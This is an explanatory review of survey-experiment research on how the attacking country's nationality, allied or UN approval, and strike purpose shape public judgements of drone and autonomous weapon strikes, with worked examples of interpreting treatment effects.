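# How nationality and framing shape public acceptance of autonomous and remote weapons

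## What these surveys measure and how the experiments work

Researchers in political science and neighbouring fields use surveys to study public acceptance of remote and autonomous weapons. This research followed the introduction of armed drones. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, a study of how Americans judge such attacks, reports that President George W. Bush authorised the first known killing by an armed drone in 2002, of an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, and that more than 100 countries now possess drones. Pollsters have asked people whether they approve of the strikes. Other researchers describe an imagined strike and vary its details, such as the country that fires, the number of dead, or whether a person chose the target, to find out which ones change people's answers.

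### Remote weapons, autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets

A remote weapon, or armed drone, is an uncrewed aircraft or other system with a distant human operator who selects the target and decides to fire. The American Predator, which flew over Afghanistan, is the familiar example. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, the robot ethicists Millar and Moon quote a description of the Predator as able to steer itself to given coordinates, while an operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release its missiles.

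A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. US military policy uses nearly the same definition, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on one. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the weapon strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal that matches a general "target profile". Whether or not the weapon uses AI, the person who activates it does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will hit or when. The Israeli Harpy drone has worked this way since the early 1990s, detecting and destroying enemy radar emitters, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* counts it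 as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Other military AI only recommends targets. The US military's Maven Smart System does this by analysing intelligence. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, as saying in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It is doubtful how much judgement humans exercise at that speed. Officers are supposed to review every target, but the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports concern that they may rely too much on the system.

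These definitions are hard to apply to some real weapons. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must approve each attack. The same aircraft could therefore be autonomous or not, depending on the rules its owner sets. Authorities also disagree about older weapons such as mines, which the ICRC treats as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and the American policy excludes. Few survey respondents will know any of this, so a question about "AI drones" leaves each of them to imagine a different machine. A usable survey has to state who or what selects the target.

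### Why public opinion matters in this debate

The Martens clause is a provision of the law of war for cases that no treaty covers. It keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". It first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899. Ticehurst recounts in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* that the clause took its name from a declaration by a Professor von Martens.

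The clause entered the debate because no treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class. Human Rights Watch, a leading voice for a ban, has urged states, experts and the general public to examine the weapons under it. If public conscience carries legal weight, someone has to find out what the public thinks, and a survey is the obvious way to do that. Millar and Moon defend public engagement on this ground. They note that the clause came up in 2014 and 2015 at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

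A 2017 ICRC blog post describes two readings of the clause. The narrow reading is that it merely confirms that customary law still binds states that have signed a treaty, in which case an opinion survey would have no direct legal effect. The broad reading, which human rights organisations have often preferred, is that humanity and public conscience can themselves support the case that a practice is illegal. Researchers also dispute whether survey answers reveal anyone's conscience at all when the question is framed with a particular wording, context or argument.

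### Why one poll question is not enough

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in twenty countries whether they approved of the United States using pilotless aircraft called drones to launch missile strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Somebody who said no might have objected to the United States, to drones, to strikes in countries the United States was not at war with, or to killing suspects without trial. Everyone got the same question, which combined all of these, so the answers cannot separate them. Millar and Moon suspect that the question measured sympathy with US foreign policy more than opinion of remote weapons.

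They point out that people can say whether their government should develop autonomous weapons to guard against terrorism without knowing what an autonomous weapon is, because they have a view about terrorism. People can still answer if the question replaces the weapon with "phased cyclotrons", a device nobody has heard of. But if the question omits the purpose and doesn't explain autonomous weapons, respondents may rely on what they have seen in films, an effect that Millar and Moon call "Terminator Bias".

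If a poll about a French strike finds more approval than an earlier poll about an American one, the nationality may explain the difference, but so may the date, the sample, the news that week or the wording. A survey experiment removes these rival explanations by giving randomly chosen groups within one survey different versions of a text or question and comparing their answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in politics, age, knowledge of drones and everything else, including traits that no one measured. If their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference in the text caused it. This difference in average answers is called the treatment effect.

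Survey experiments are still a minority in the wider research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI of every kind. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments.

Respondents usually read a vignette, a short scenario. For example, *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* recruited 555 Americans online in March 2021 and randomly divided them into five groups. All of them read that Country A had used a drone in Country B and had killed a terrorist who was planning to attack Country A, along with one civilian. Four of the groups also read two further details, each group in a different combination. One detail was that Country A either lets its allies approve its strikes or prefers to act without consulting anyone. The other presented drones either as "a tactic against terrorists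 on the battlefield" or as a pillar of national strategy. The fifth group read neither detail and served as the control, or baseline.

The design changes several facts at once, a common weakness in vignettes. In the "strategy" version, Country A also has the most drones in the world, bases across the globe and a preference for drone strikes over raids. In the "tactic" version, it has few drones, no such bases and the opposite preference. A difference between the two groups therefore can't be attributed to any one of these facts alone. American respondents may also have recognised the "strategy" version of Country A as the United States, despite the fictional name.

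Random assignment is also different from random sampling. It makes the groups comparable with one another, but not typical of the country. The participants in this study were somewhat younger, more educated and more often white than Americans in general. An effect found among them is real for them, but its size may differ in the wider population.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A researcher writes a vignette in which the respondents' own country fires a missile from a drone and kills a militia commander. Of 500 people who read that no civilians died, 60% approve of the strike. Of 500 who read that ten civilians died, 45% approve. The treatment effect of the ten deaths is 45 minus 60, or minus 15 percentage points.

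Another 1,000 people would have given slightly different figures. The usual measure of that uncertainty is the standard error, which for a difference between two percentages is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, so the data fit a true effect anywhere from about minus 21 to minus 9. (If the researcher repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated like this would contain the true effect.) Zero lies well outside, and chance is a poor explanation of the gap. Small groups blur the picture quickly. With about 111 people in each group, as in the 2021 drone study, the same two percentages would carry an interval of about 13 points either way.

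Minus 15 is a net figure. The deaths may have turned 15 people in every hundred against the strike, or turned 20 against it and 5 in favour. No respondent read both versions, so the experiment cannot show which happened.

A double standard means approving of an act but condemning the same act when only the actor or victim changes. To look for one, the researcher changes only the country that carries out the strike. Two further groups of 500 read the same text with a rival country named as the attacker.

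| Striking country | No civilians died | Ten civilians died | Effect of the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| A rival | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Gap between the countries | 10 points | 15 points | 5 points |

With ten deaths in both versions, approval is 15 points higher when the respondents' own country carries out the act than when the rival does. With no deaths, the gap is 10 points. Each gap has an interval of about 6 points either way, so both are clearly above zero. The deaths lower approval by 20 points for the rival and 15 for the respondents' own country. This 5-point difference has a wider interval, about 8.5 points either way, because it combines the uncertainty of all four groups. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that people punish a rival more heavily for killing civilians. Four times as many respondents, 8,000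 in all, would halve the interval and might be enough to tell. Testing whether one influence strengthens another requires a much larger survey than testing a single influence.

Giving each person only one version also helps hide the purpose of the question. People who saw both countries side by side would guess it, and many would take care to answer consistently.

A country's name can change what respondents assume about a strike, and a larger sample does not fix this. Respondents who read that a rival fired the missile may assume that its intelligence was worse, that its claim of self-defence was false, or that more people died than the text states. They would then be applying the same standard to different assumed facts. Researchers can reduce the problem by stating the disputed facts in the vignette, or by asking afterwards what respondents believed about the strike. *The Moral Legitimacy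 of Drone Strikes* used Countries A and B partly to keep out such preconceptions. That is sensible for a study of allied approval, but it cannot measure the effect of nationality itself.

### Conjoint experiments

Vignettes become hard to use as the number of details grows. Three countries that might carry out the strike, two locations, allied approval or none, three death tolls and two types of weapon make 72 versions, and hardly any survey has enough respondents for 72 groups of useful size. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge options whose several attributes all vary at random. Typically, a respondent sees two strikes side by side, each with its own randomly drawn country, location, approval, death toll and weapon, chooses the more acceptable one, and repeats this with several new pairs.

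If 1,000 people judge five pairs each, the researcher has 10,000 described strikes. To find the effect of civilian deaths, the researcher compares all the strikes with ten deaths to all those with none. The computer drew the other attributes independently, so they balance out between the two groups. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 strikes provide less information than 10,000 separate respondents would, and the analysis has to allow for that. The estimated effect is an average over the mix of strikes in the study. If a death toll matters greatly when a rival fires and very little when an ally does, the estimate will fall somewhere in between unless the researcher analyzes the two cases separately.

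A choice between two strikes also forces people who would reject both to pick one. If most respondents pick the remote weapon, they prefer it to the autonomous one but may still want neither.

### Support, preference, legitimacy and legality

The wording of the final question determines what a study measures, but Biały and colleagues complain that studies of AI use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. They define "acceptance" as willingness to use a technology oneself, which suits chatbots but makes little sense for weapons, because the public can only accept or reject their use by an armed force. Researchers can ask about that in at least four ways.

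Support is whether the respondent approves of a strike or wants it to happen. Preference is how the respondent ranks weapons against each other, as in the conjoint choice. Perceived legitimacy is how rightful the respondent thinks the strike is. The 2021 drone study measured this on a scale from 1 ("not morally legitimate") to 10 ("very morally legitimate") and was designed to keep it separate from compliance with international law. Legality depends on the law and the facts, so a survey can record only whether people believe a strike was lawful.

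A person can support a strike and doubt its legitimacy without contradicting herself. For example, a respondent might read that her country's drone has killed a bomb-maker abroad, outside any war, along with two of his neighbours. She supports the strike because he was about to attack her city, but she would rather soldiers had arrested him, and if a machine had to be used, she prefers one with a human operator. She rates the strike's legitimacy at 4 out of 10 because no other government agreed to it and the neighbours had done nothing, and she thinks it probably broke international law. A yes-or-no approval question would count her as a supporter, while a legitimacy scale would place her among the critics.

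## Which country carries out the strike

Pew's international polls on armed drones asked only about American strikes. In the twenty-country poll described above, conducted in spring 2012, 62% of Americans approved of the strikes, while most of the other publics were heavily opposed (Pew Research Center, 2013).

Later polls covered more countries. In 2013 at least half of respondents disapproved in 31 of 39 countries, according to Dawn's *Drone strikes unpopular across globe, says US survey*. By 2014 Pew was polling in 44 countries, and Time's *Americans Support Drone Strikes, Rest of World Begs to Differ* reported that more than half of respondents supported the strikes in only three of them. These are some of the 2014 figures, which Dawn (2014) printed, and for Pakistan The Peninsula's *Majority against drone strikes* (2014):

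| Country | Approve of US strikes | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 65% | 27% |
| Kenya | 53% | 38% |
| United States | 52% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 42% | 39% |
| China | 35% | 52% |
| Tunisia | 17% | 77% |
| Russia | 7% | 78% |
| Malaysia | 6% | 80% |
| Pakistan | 3% | 66% |

Israelis approved of American strikes more than Americans did, so loyalty to one's own country cannot explain the whole ranking. Experience of terrorism doesn't explain it either. Dawn mentions terrorism when discussing the Nigerian result, but it also reports that majorities opposed the strikes in Britain and Spain, which it counts as major victims of terrorism.

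In an earlier survey of Pakistan, Pew instead asked about drone attacks that the United States would conduct "in conjunction with the Pakistani government" against extremist leaders. Lawfare, a security and law site, reports that 23% supported them, 32% opposed them and 45% gave no answer. Support in 2014 was 3%, and the mention of Pakistan's own government may explain some of the difference. But Pew asked this version only of people who had heard of the strikes, and there were several years of bombing between the two surveys.

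### The same strike by one's own country or another

Testing whether people object to the attacker requires a study that varies the attacker. *Multilateralism and Public Support for Drone Strikes* (Lushenko, Raman and Kreps, 2022) did this with a representative sample of about 1,800 people in France and the United States. Hanchett's summary of the study, *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* (2022), illustrates the contrast between the two countries with strikes from 2021. France sought UN backing before using a drone to kill Adnan al-Sahrawi, the leader of Islamic State in western Africa. Soon afterwards, the United States killed two al-Qaeda leaders in Syria, acting alone.

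French and American respondents both gave more support to strikes with UN approval and thought them more legitimate. The French rated strikes without approval as less legitimate whether France or another country had fired, but Americans rated them as more legitimate, and supported them more, when the United States had fired. Hanchett gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Hanchett also does not quote the vignettes or list the other countries that carried out strikes, so it is unclear whether Americans judged an ally that acted without UN approval as harshly as a rival.

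The American result could mean that Americans favor their own country in general, or that they exempt it from needing UN approval. In the first case, they might rate everything the United States does one point higher on a ten-point scale, but they could still want it to get approval as much as any other country. In the second, approval might add two points to a foreign strike and nothing to an American one. Telling these apart requires ratings of both American and foreign strikes, with and without approval.

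French respondents rated a French strike lower when it lacked UN approval, which loyalty to France alone would not explain. Each public may instead have been endorsing what it was used to, since France usually asks for UN approval and the United States usually does not. Some respondents may also have cared about legality and treated UN approval as evidence that a strike was legal. Hanchett reports that support was higher when people perceived a strike as complying with international law.

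The researchers described a related experiment, with 909 French and 914 American respondents, in Brookings' *What makes a drone strike "legitimate" in the eyes of the public?*. They write that people in both countries saw a strike by their own country as more legitimate than one by another country, and that this preference was stronger among Americans. However, the vignettes described a fictional country, and the article does not explain how respondents came to compare their own country with others, so the finding is weaker evidence of national bias than it seems.

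Lushenko and Raman later wrote a book on the subject. Reviewing it in *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, Chapa accepts that they show a difference between American and French views but considers their definition of legitimacy inadequate. If "legitimacy" suggests "lawful" to many French readers and "justified" to many Americans, the UN's absence will lower the French ratings more, even if the two groups hold the same moral views.

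### Pakistan: what people believe happened

Respondents in France and the United States judged strikes on other countries' territory. For *What Shapes Civilian Beliefs about Violent Events?* (2019), the political scientist Daniel Silverman studied people in Pakistan, whose own country was under attack. The survey firm IPOR interviewed 1,000 adults for him across Pakistan's four provinces in December 2014. Respondents read about an air strike against insurgents and were then asked what they believed had happened, not only whether they approved. Silverman varied the features of the strike, including who had carried it out and how many people it had killed.

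The attacker's identity and the respondents' existing loyalties had the most influence on what they believed about the facts of a strike. The reported casualties had a smaller effect. Pakistanis who read about similar strikes therefore believed different things about what had happened, depending on who had dropped the bombs.

Silverman's explanation is motivated reasoning, the habit of forming factual beliefs that fit what one already thinks. Someone who distrusts the United States expects it to bomb carelessly, and so concludes that a particular strike was careless. In The Monkey Cage's *Does U.S. drone warfare in countries like Pakistan really cause blowback?* (2018), he argues that this habit is too dangerous for people who live under the bombing, who need to know whom the drones are targeting because misjudging this could get them killed.

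Some support for this comes from the tribal areas of the north-west, where the strikes took place. These areas held about 2% of Pakistan's population and lay outside the four provinces at the time, so Silverman's experiment mostly reached people who knew the strikes from the news. The political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed 147 residents of North Waziristan, the district that received 71% of the American strikes, and found broad support for them. In interview data from the area, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), 79% of respondents endorsed drones, 64% believed the strikes hit militants accurately and 56% believed they seldom killed anyone else.

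On those figures, at least 23% of interviewees endorsed drones without believing that civilian deaths were rare. They may have been comparing drones with the alternatives. Silverman describes the methods of the Pakistani army and the militants in the same districts as relatively indiscriminate, and a resident could prefer an American drone to Pakistani artillery while disliking both. Opinions about a foreign attacker depend on which other attackers respondents have in mind, and answers to a question about the United States alone don't show this.

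*Factual Misperceptions in the US Drone Campaign in Pakistan* (2024), a chapter of Silverman's book on wartime misinformation, reports that people elsewhere in Pakistan assumed many more civilian deaths, and that this assumption was among the strongest influences on opposition to the strikes. Silverman treats the assumption as an error because he considers the campaign quite precise, but many journalists, scholars and activists have disagreed. If they are right, distrust of the United States led these Pakistanis closer to the truth than he allows. His experiment avoids the dispute because it varied the attacker within an account he wrote himself.

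### Afghanistan: harm by foreigners and harm by the Taliban

*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Imai and Blair, 2011) compares the effects of harm by the Taliban with those of harm by ISAF, the NATO-led foreign force. Early in 2011, interviewers surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan, where the insurgency was strongest. The team left women out because interviewing them there was difficult. The Taliban controlled much of the territory, and the survey firm had to negotiate access with local elders and sometimes with Taliban leaders. Villagers had good reason not to tell a stranger what they thought of the Taliban, particularly since about three other people were typically listening.

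They used an endorsement experiment, which measures support for a group without asking people to declare it. Each man gave his opinion of four reforms that ISAF and the Taliban had both backed in public, such as building new prisons to relieve overcrowding. A random third of the men heard the proposals with no sponsor named, another third were told they came from the Taliban, and the rest were told they came from "foreign forces". If men like the same prison reform less when foreign forces propose it, the difference measures their dislike of foreign forces.

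Lyall and his co-authors then compared men who reported that one side had harmed them or their families with men who reported no such harm. Those who reported harm by ISAF supported ISAF much less and the Taliban much more. Those who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban slightly less, but did not support ISAF more. The researchers estimated this asymmetry at 0.42 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of respondents' views on reform. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.81, which is evidence that the asymmetry exists but leaves its size very uncertain.

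People judge the same harm differently depending on who causes it, and researchers attribute this to intergroup bias. People blame the circumstances when their own side does harm, but they blame outsiders' character for the same act. A Pashtun villager might think that the Taliban had no choice but to fight from his orchard, and that ISAF shelled it because foreigners do not care about Afghans.

The researchers randomized only the endorsements. The harm was real and self-reported, and the men who suffered it may already have differed from their neighbours. ISAF probably fought hardest where the Taliban had most support, which would produce some of the same pattern without any bias. The researchers adjusted for earlier violence, territorial control, income, tribe and other factors, but only for those they had measured. The reports of harm may also be biased. As the researchers note, victims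 often blame foreign occupiers for damage that rebels did. Taliban sympathizers who blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs would make the effect look stronger.

Among men ISAF had harmed, those it later approached to make amends were 0.91 standard deviations less favourable to the Taliban than those it ignored. Lyall and colleagues conclude that these approaches nearly cancelled the political damage. But ISAF approached few men and chose them haphazardly, so it may have reached mostly the friendlier victims. If the effect is real, people revised their view of a foreign attacker's character when it behaved unexpectedly.

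### What else a country's name tells people

Silverman was studying beliefs, but his result also complicates attempts to measure bias by swapping one country's name for another. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe the general problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. An experiment that changes one feature of a scenario shows that feature's effect only if the versions are "information equivalent", meaning that respondents assume the same things about everything else. But respondents often make different assumptions. When a vignette calls a country a democracy, for example, readers also change their minds about where it is.

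A country's name carries much more than that, from its likely aims to the quality of its intelligence. If the belief that matters is whether officers checked the target properly, the gap in approval between two attackers has two parts:

gap = direct effect of the name + (difference in belief × effect of the belief on approval)

In the previous section's invented example, 45% approved when their own country killed a militia commander and ten civilians, and 30% approved when a rival did. Suppose that 70% of those who read about their own country assumed a proper check, compared with 40% of those who read about the rival, and that assuming a proper check raises approval by 30 points whichever country fires. The difference in belief then accounts for 0.30 × 30 = 9 points of the 15-point gap in approval. If everyone assumed the same about the check, the gap would be 6 points.

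Whether the 9 points count as a double standard depends on why respondents doubt the rival's care. A respondent who knows that the rival has bombed hospitals has a reason for doubt. Another may doubt the rival only because it is the rival. This second respondent applies the same moral standard to both countries but demands more evidence from the rival. Better evidence could change her answer, but it would not affect the 6 points.

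Asking respondents afterwards what they assumed does not establish whether the assumption shaped their answer, because the researcher randomly assigned the country but not the belief. People who already condemn the rival may justify their answer by saying that the rival skipped the checks. The calculation would then attribute some of the effect of hostility to the belief.

According to PoliSciData's summary of the paper, stating a background detail in the vignette evens out beliefs about that detail and closely related ones, but not less related ones. For example, a sentence saying that independent investigators confirmed the target's identity would deal with doubts about the intelligence, but readers could still suspect the rival of wanting a military base in the area.

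Dafoe and his co-authors also consider writing a natural experiment into the story, so that something close to chance decides the feature being studied. For a drone strike, the vignette could describe two countries that patrol the same area on alternate days for one mission, under the same rules and with shared intelligence. If France fires because the target appears on its day, respondents can infer nothing else about the strike from France's involvement. This design can balance all the background beliefs at once, but it brings its own complications. One is that rivals seldom share a patrol, so the stories that best isolate the country's name may be the hardest for respondents to believe.

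### Which side has the just cause

A country's name may suggest its aims, so researchers can separate the two by using imaginary countries and varying the aims. Sagan and Valentino (2019) did this in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* with Eastland and Westria, two imaginary countries thousands of miles from the United States. In August 2014, a representative sample of 750 Americans read news stories about an assault by Eastland's soldiers on a Westrian military base, in which 500 Westrian soldiers died.

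Some readers saw a story in which Eastland had invaded without provocation and seized two oil fields. Others saw one in which Westria had invaded first and Eastland was counterattacking. To make clear who was in the wrong, the stories quoted the UN Secretary-General and an expert on the laws of war condemning the invader. In half of these versions, no civilians died. In the other half, Eastland's soldiers captured the base and then executed 48 unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers. The table shows how many readers agreed that the soldiers who carried out the attack had "acted ethically".

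| What the soldiers did | Eastland was defending itself | Eastland was the aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Killed only soldiers | 62.8% | 22.0% |
| Also executed 48 civilians | 34.4% | 16.5% |

More readers thought the soldiers ethical when they had massacred civilians in a just war than when they had obeyed the rules in an unjust one. When the soldiers fought for the aggressor, the massacre made no statistically significant difference to how ethical readers thought they were, perhaps because approval was already so low. Readers were also more willing to punish the aggressor's soldiers. When Eastland was the aggressor, 73.1% thought Westria would be justified in imprisoning the soldiers responsible for the massacre, compared with 50.6% when Eastland was defending itself. A fifth group of readers, who learned that the aggressor's soldiers were reluctant conscripts, were no more forgiving.

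The American readers excused whichever side they thought was in the right. Patriotism cannot explain this, because they had no loyalty to Eastland. Americans who excuse their own army may therefore be following a rule they would apply to any army with a just cause, and the bias may enter earlier, when they decide whose cause is just.

Sagan and Valentino report an Israeli experiment by Benbaji, Falk and Feldman in which participants imagined commanding a unit ordered to capture a hill. Among those told that their side had started the war to take newly discovered gas deposits, more than half failed to identify the opposing side as the just one. If imagining oneself on the aggressor's side has this effect, real citizenship and wartime press coverage should have a stronger one, though the experiment tested neither.

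In experiments reported in *Just business?* (Pomeroy and Rathbun, 2023), Americans and Russians both condemned an attack on a third country, whether the attacker needed water for its population or wanted oil for its economy. Rival publics that both condemn aggression can still disagree about actual wars if each believes the other side started them.

Real identities produce large differences too. Sagan and Valentino cite a 2002 Gallup survey that asked half the respondents about a captured Taliban soldier who was held outdoors in an eight-foot cell, and blindfolded and bound whenever his captors moved him. The other half were asked about an American soldier in the same conditions. 20% found the treatment unacceptable for the Taliban soldier, and 46% for the American. Gallup changed only one word, but a few months after the attacks of September 2001, "Taliban" also implied an unjust cause and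 a dangerous prisoner. The 26-point gap therefore combines partiality towards Americans with the kind of licence that Eastland received.

### Designs that could isolate bias

To isolate bias against a country, a vignette would have to hold constant the target, the evidence against him, the strike's purpose and legal basis, the weapon and the number of dead, and describe them so fully that the attacker's name added nothing about any of them. Each study above meets part of this standard. Sagan and Valentino keep the countries the same and vary which one started the war, which isolates the effect of the war's cause and deliberately excludes nationality. Silverman varies both the attacker and the casualties, so he can compare their effects. He finds that respondents' beliefs depend on the attacker, which is direct evidence that the versions are not information equivalent. The French and American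 experiment compares different attackers with and without UN approval, but specifying approval does not control what people assume about the intelligence behind the strike or the attacker's motive.

Even a perfect vignette that names a country would not show which of the country's traits respondents are reacting to. For a German reader, Russia differs from France in being a rival, an autocracy and a nuclear power with a much larger arsenal. A researcher can separate such traits by leaving the country unnamed and varying them one at a time. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes a six-country study in which Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf did something similar for military interventions. Its sixteen scenarios varied whether the victim of an invasion was an ally, whether it was a democracy, whether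 the respondents' own country had high or low stakes in the conflict, and whether intervening would be costly. An alliance raised support for intervening, most in Britain and least in India and Brazil.

In that study, the country that intervened was always the respondent's own. Applying the same method to the attacker would show whether people are more accepting of strikes by allies, by democracies or merely by countries that resemble their own. It would miss reactions to a specific country, such as those shaped by the memory of a particular war. To measure those, a researcher has to name the country and accept some of the assumptions that respondents attach to the name.

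All of these studies of attackers concern drones, other air strikes or conventional troops. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the targeting risks and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The attacker's nationality could matter more for autonomous weapons than for drones, because few people can judge targeting software and many may rely on the reputation of the country that uses it. It could also matter less, if people object to a machine choosing whom to kill no matter who owns it.

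## Where the strike takes place and who approved it

American drones have killed al-Qaeda members in Afghanistan, where American troops were at war, and in Pakistan, where they were not. French drones attacked al-Qaeda's affiliates in Mali, in consultation with a UN peacekeeping mission. In *Drone Strike*, Lushenko (2023), a political scientist and US Army officer, argues that the public distinguishes such campaigns by why a country uses drones and who restrains it. He has tested this idea in several experiments.

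### Four kinds of strike

In his scheme, a tactical strike serves an immediate and limited military aim, such as defending troops under fire. It takes place inside a declared theatre, a publicly recognised zone of armed conflict. A strategic strike is part of a longer campaign, often to kill an enemy's leaders, and usually takes place outside any declared theatre. Political leaders tend to authorise it themselves, and it may violate another country's sovereignty.

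Under unilateral constraint, a state sets its own limits. President Obama, for example, required "near certainty" that a strike would kill no civilians. Under multilateral constraint, the state must also satisfy its allies or a body such as the UN. Lushenko gives a real example of each combination:

| | The state limits itself | Others must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | US strikes on al-Qaeda in Pakistan | US strikes in Libya in 2011 |
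| Tactical | The conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh | French strikes in Mali |

The scheme assumes that a strike's location matches its purpose, but often it does not. Chapa, a philosopher and US Air Force officer, gives the example of Faruq al-Qatari, a senior al-Qaeda leader whom the United States targeted in Afghanistan in 2016. The strike took place in a declared theatre, but it was deliberate, had a long-term purpose and did not support ground troops, so it fits neither the tactical nor the strategic category. In records of strikes in Afghanistan from 2015 to 2020, Chapa counts 59 that protected troops and 31 that targeted terrorists. Those 31, about a third of the strikes with a known purpose, fall outside the scheme, but the purpose of most strikes in the records is unknown.

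Lushenko's definition of "tactical" also shifts. His article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, lists the "elimination of an enemy leader" among tactical aims, which would bring the al-Qatari strike closer to the tactical category. Someone who prefers "tactical" strikes could be responding to the place, the purpose or the presence of friendly troops.

### The 2021 experiment

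Lushenko first tested the scheme in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*. Its survey, described in the first section, asked about a strike by Country A that killed a terrorist and one civilian in Country B. Respondents in the four main groups rated the strike's legitimacy 6.2 out of 10 on average. The table compares each group with the control group, after adjusting for sex, education, politics and attitudes to military force.

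| Country A's strike | Difference in legitimacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical, allies approve | +1.11 | 0.49 to 1.74 |
| Strategic, allies approve | +0.27 | −0.33 to 0.87 |
| Tactical, acting alone | +0.13 | −0.47 to 0.74 |
| Strategic, acting alone | −0.11 | −0.70 to 0.47 |

Allied approval added 0.98 points to tactical strikes and 0.38 to strategic ones. The study concludes that approval helps most when the strike is tactical, but the evidence for this is weak. Individual ratings typically differed from the regression's predictions by 2.31 points, and each group had about 100 people, so the gap of 0.60 between the two effects has a 95% interval of roughly

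1.96 × 2.31 × √(1/92 + 1/107 + 1/120 + 1/102) ≈ 0.89

points either way, which includes zero. The simpler results are more secure. On average, approval added about 0.7 points and the tactical version about 0.5, and chance would rarely produce either. Respondents' own attitudes mattered at least as much. Each step up a five-point scale of agreement that military force has a role in world affairs went with a rating 1.15 points higher.

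The Modern War Institute article presents the preference for tactical strikes as a preference for strikes in declared theatres, but none of the vignettes mentioned one. Respondents may have trusted the tactical country because it seldom used drones. The article also reports that Americans "get confused" when countries carry out strikes within their own borders. Respondents who read about a tactical strike without approval took about two minutes longer to finish the survey, which Lushenko attributes to conflicting intuitions. But their vignette described Country A attacking Country B, not a strike within a country's own borders.

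Respondents also rated, from 1 to 10, how responsible Country A was for the civilian's death. They held it almost half a point more responsible when it acted without outside approval, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker than for the legitimacy ratings. Lushenko concludes that a country whose tactical strikes have outside approval can "altogether escape moral culpability", because readers of that version blamed Country A about as much as the control group did. But the control group had read about the same death and knew nothing of any approval, so the similar ratings mean that approval left blame roughly unchanged. Escaping blame would require a rating near 1. Only the group that read about a strategic strike without approval differed clearly from the control group, and it blamed Country A more.

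The vignettes also gave respondents a reason to blame Country A less when its allies had approved the strike. In that version, the allies could verify the intelligence, confirm the target's location and enforce measures to protect civilians. When Country A acted alone, only its political leaders provided oversight. Respondents who blamed it less when its allies had approved may have been giving it credit for taking more care, rather than applying a double standard.

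### French and American respondents

The experiment that Brookings reported added a civilian death as a third variable. Combining two purposes, two kinds of constraint, and one civilian death or none produced eight groups. A ninth, the control group, read only that Country X used drones to kill terrorists abroad and had struck a terrorist in Country Y. About 100 people in each surveyed country read each version.

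Americans rated strategic strikes as the most legitimate, and they preferred strikes with outside approval only if a civilian died. French respondents gave their highest ratings to tactical strikes with outside approval, whether or not a civilian died. Chapa considers this contrast the strongest contribution of Lushenko and Raman's book about the survey.

The American preference for strategic strikes contradicts the 2021 result, in which Americans preferred tactical ones. The two experiments' findings on approval are consistent, because every strike in the 2021 vignettes killed a civilian. The experiments used different samples and described the strategic country differently. In 2021, that country was distinguished by its drone fleet and bases. In the later survey, its leaders frequently used drones for targeted killing in support of national objectives, "even if doing so erodes the sovereignty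 of other states". If changing the description can reverse the preference, neither result shows that Americans have a settled view of strategic strikes.

Chapa objects that the phrase about sovereignty implies to respondents that strategic strikes are wrong. The phrase could explain part of the French preference for tactical strikes, but not why Americans rated strategic strikes highest. Without it, Americans might have rated those strikes even higher.

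He also complains that respondents learned a good deal about Country X but almost nothing about the person it killed, except that he was "a terrorist". The terrorist might have been about to bomb a market, or he might have joined a group because he had no other way to feed his family. Respondents had to guess, and then weigh the civilian's death against an unspecified benefit. The 2021 vignettes were slightly better because respondents read that the terrorist had been planning to attack Country A.

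The instructions defined legitimacy as "how right or wrong you perceive the strike to be". Chapa argues that legitimacy normally belongs to an institution or system, such as a court, and not to a single act. Someone can accept that France has the right to use armed drones and still condemn a particular French strike. He suspects that many people rated Country X's general practice instead of the one strike they were asked about, because the vignettes described the practice first.

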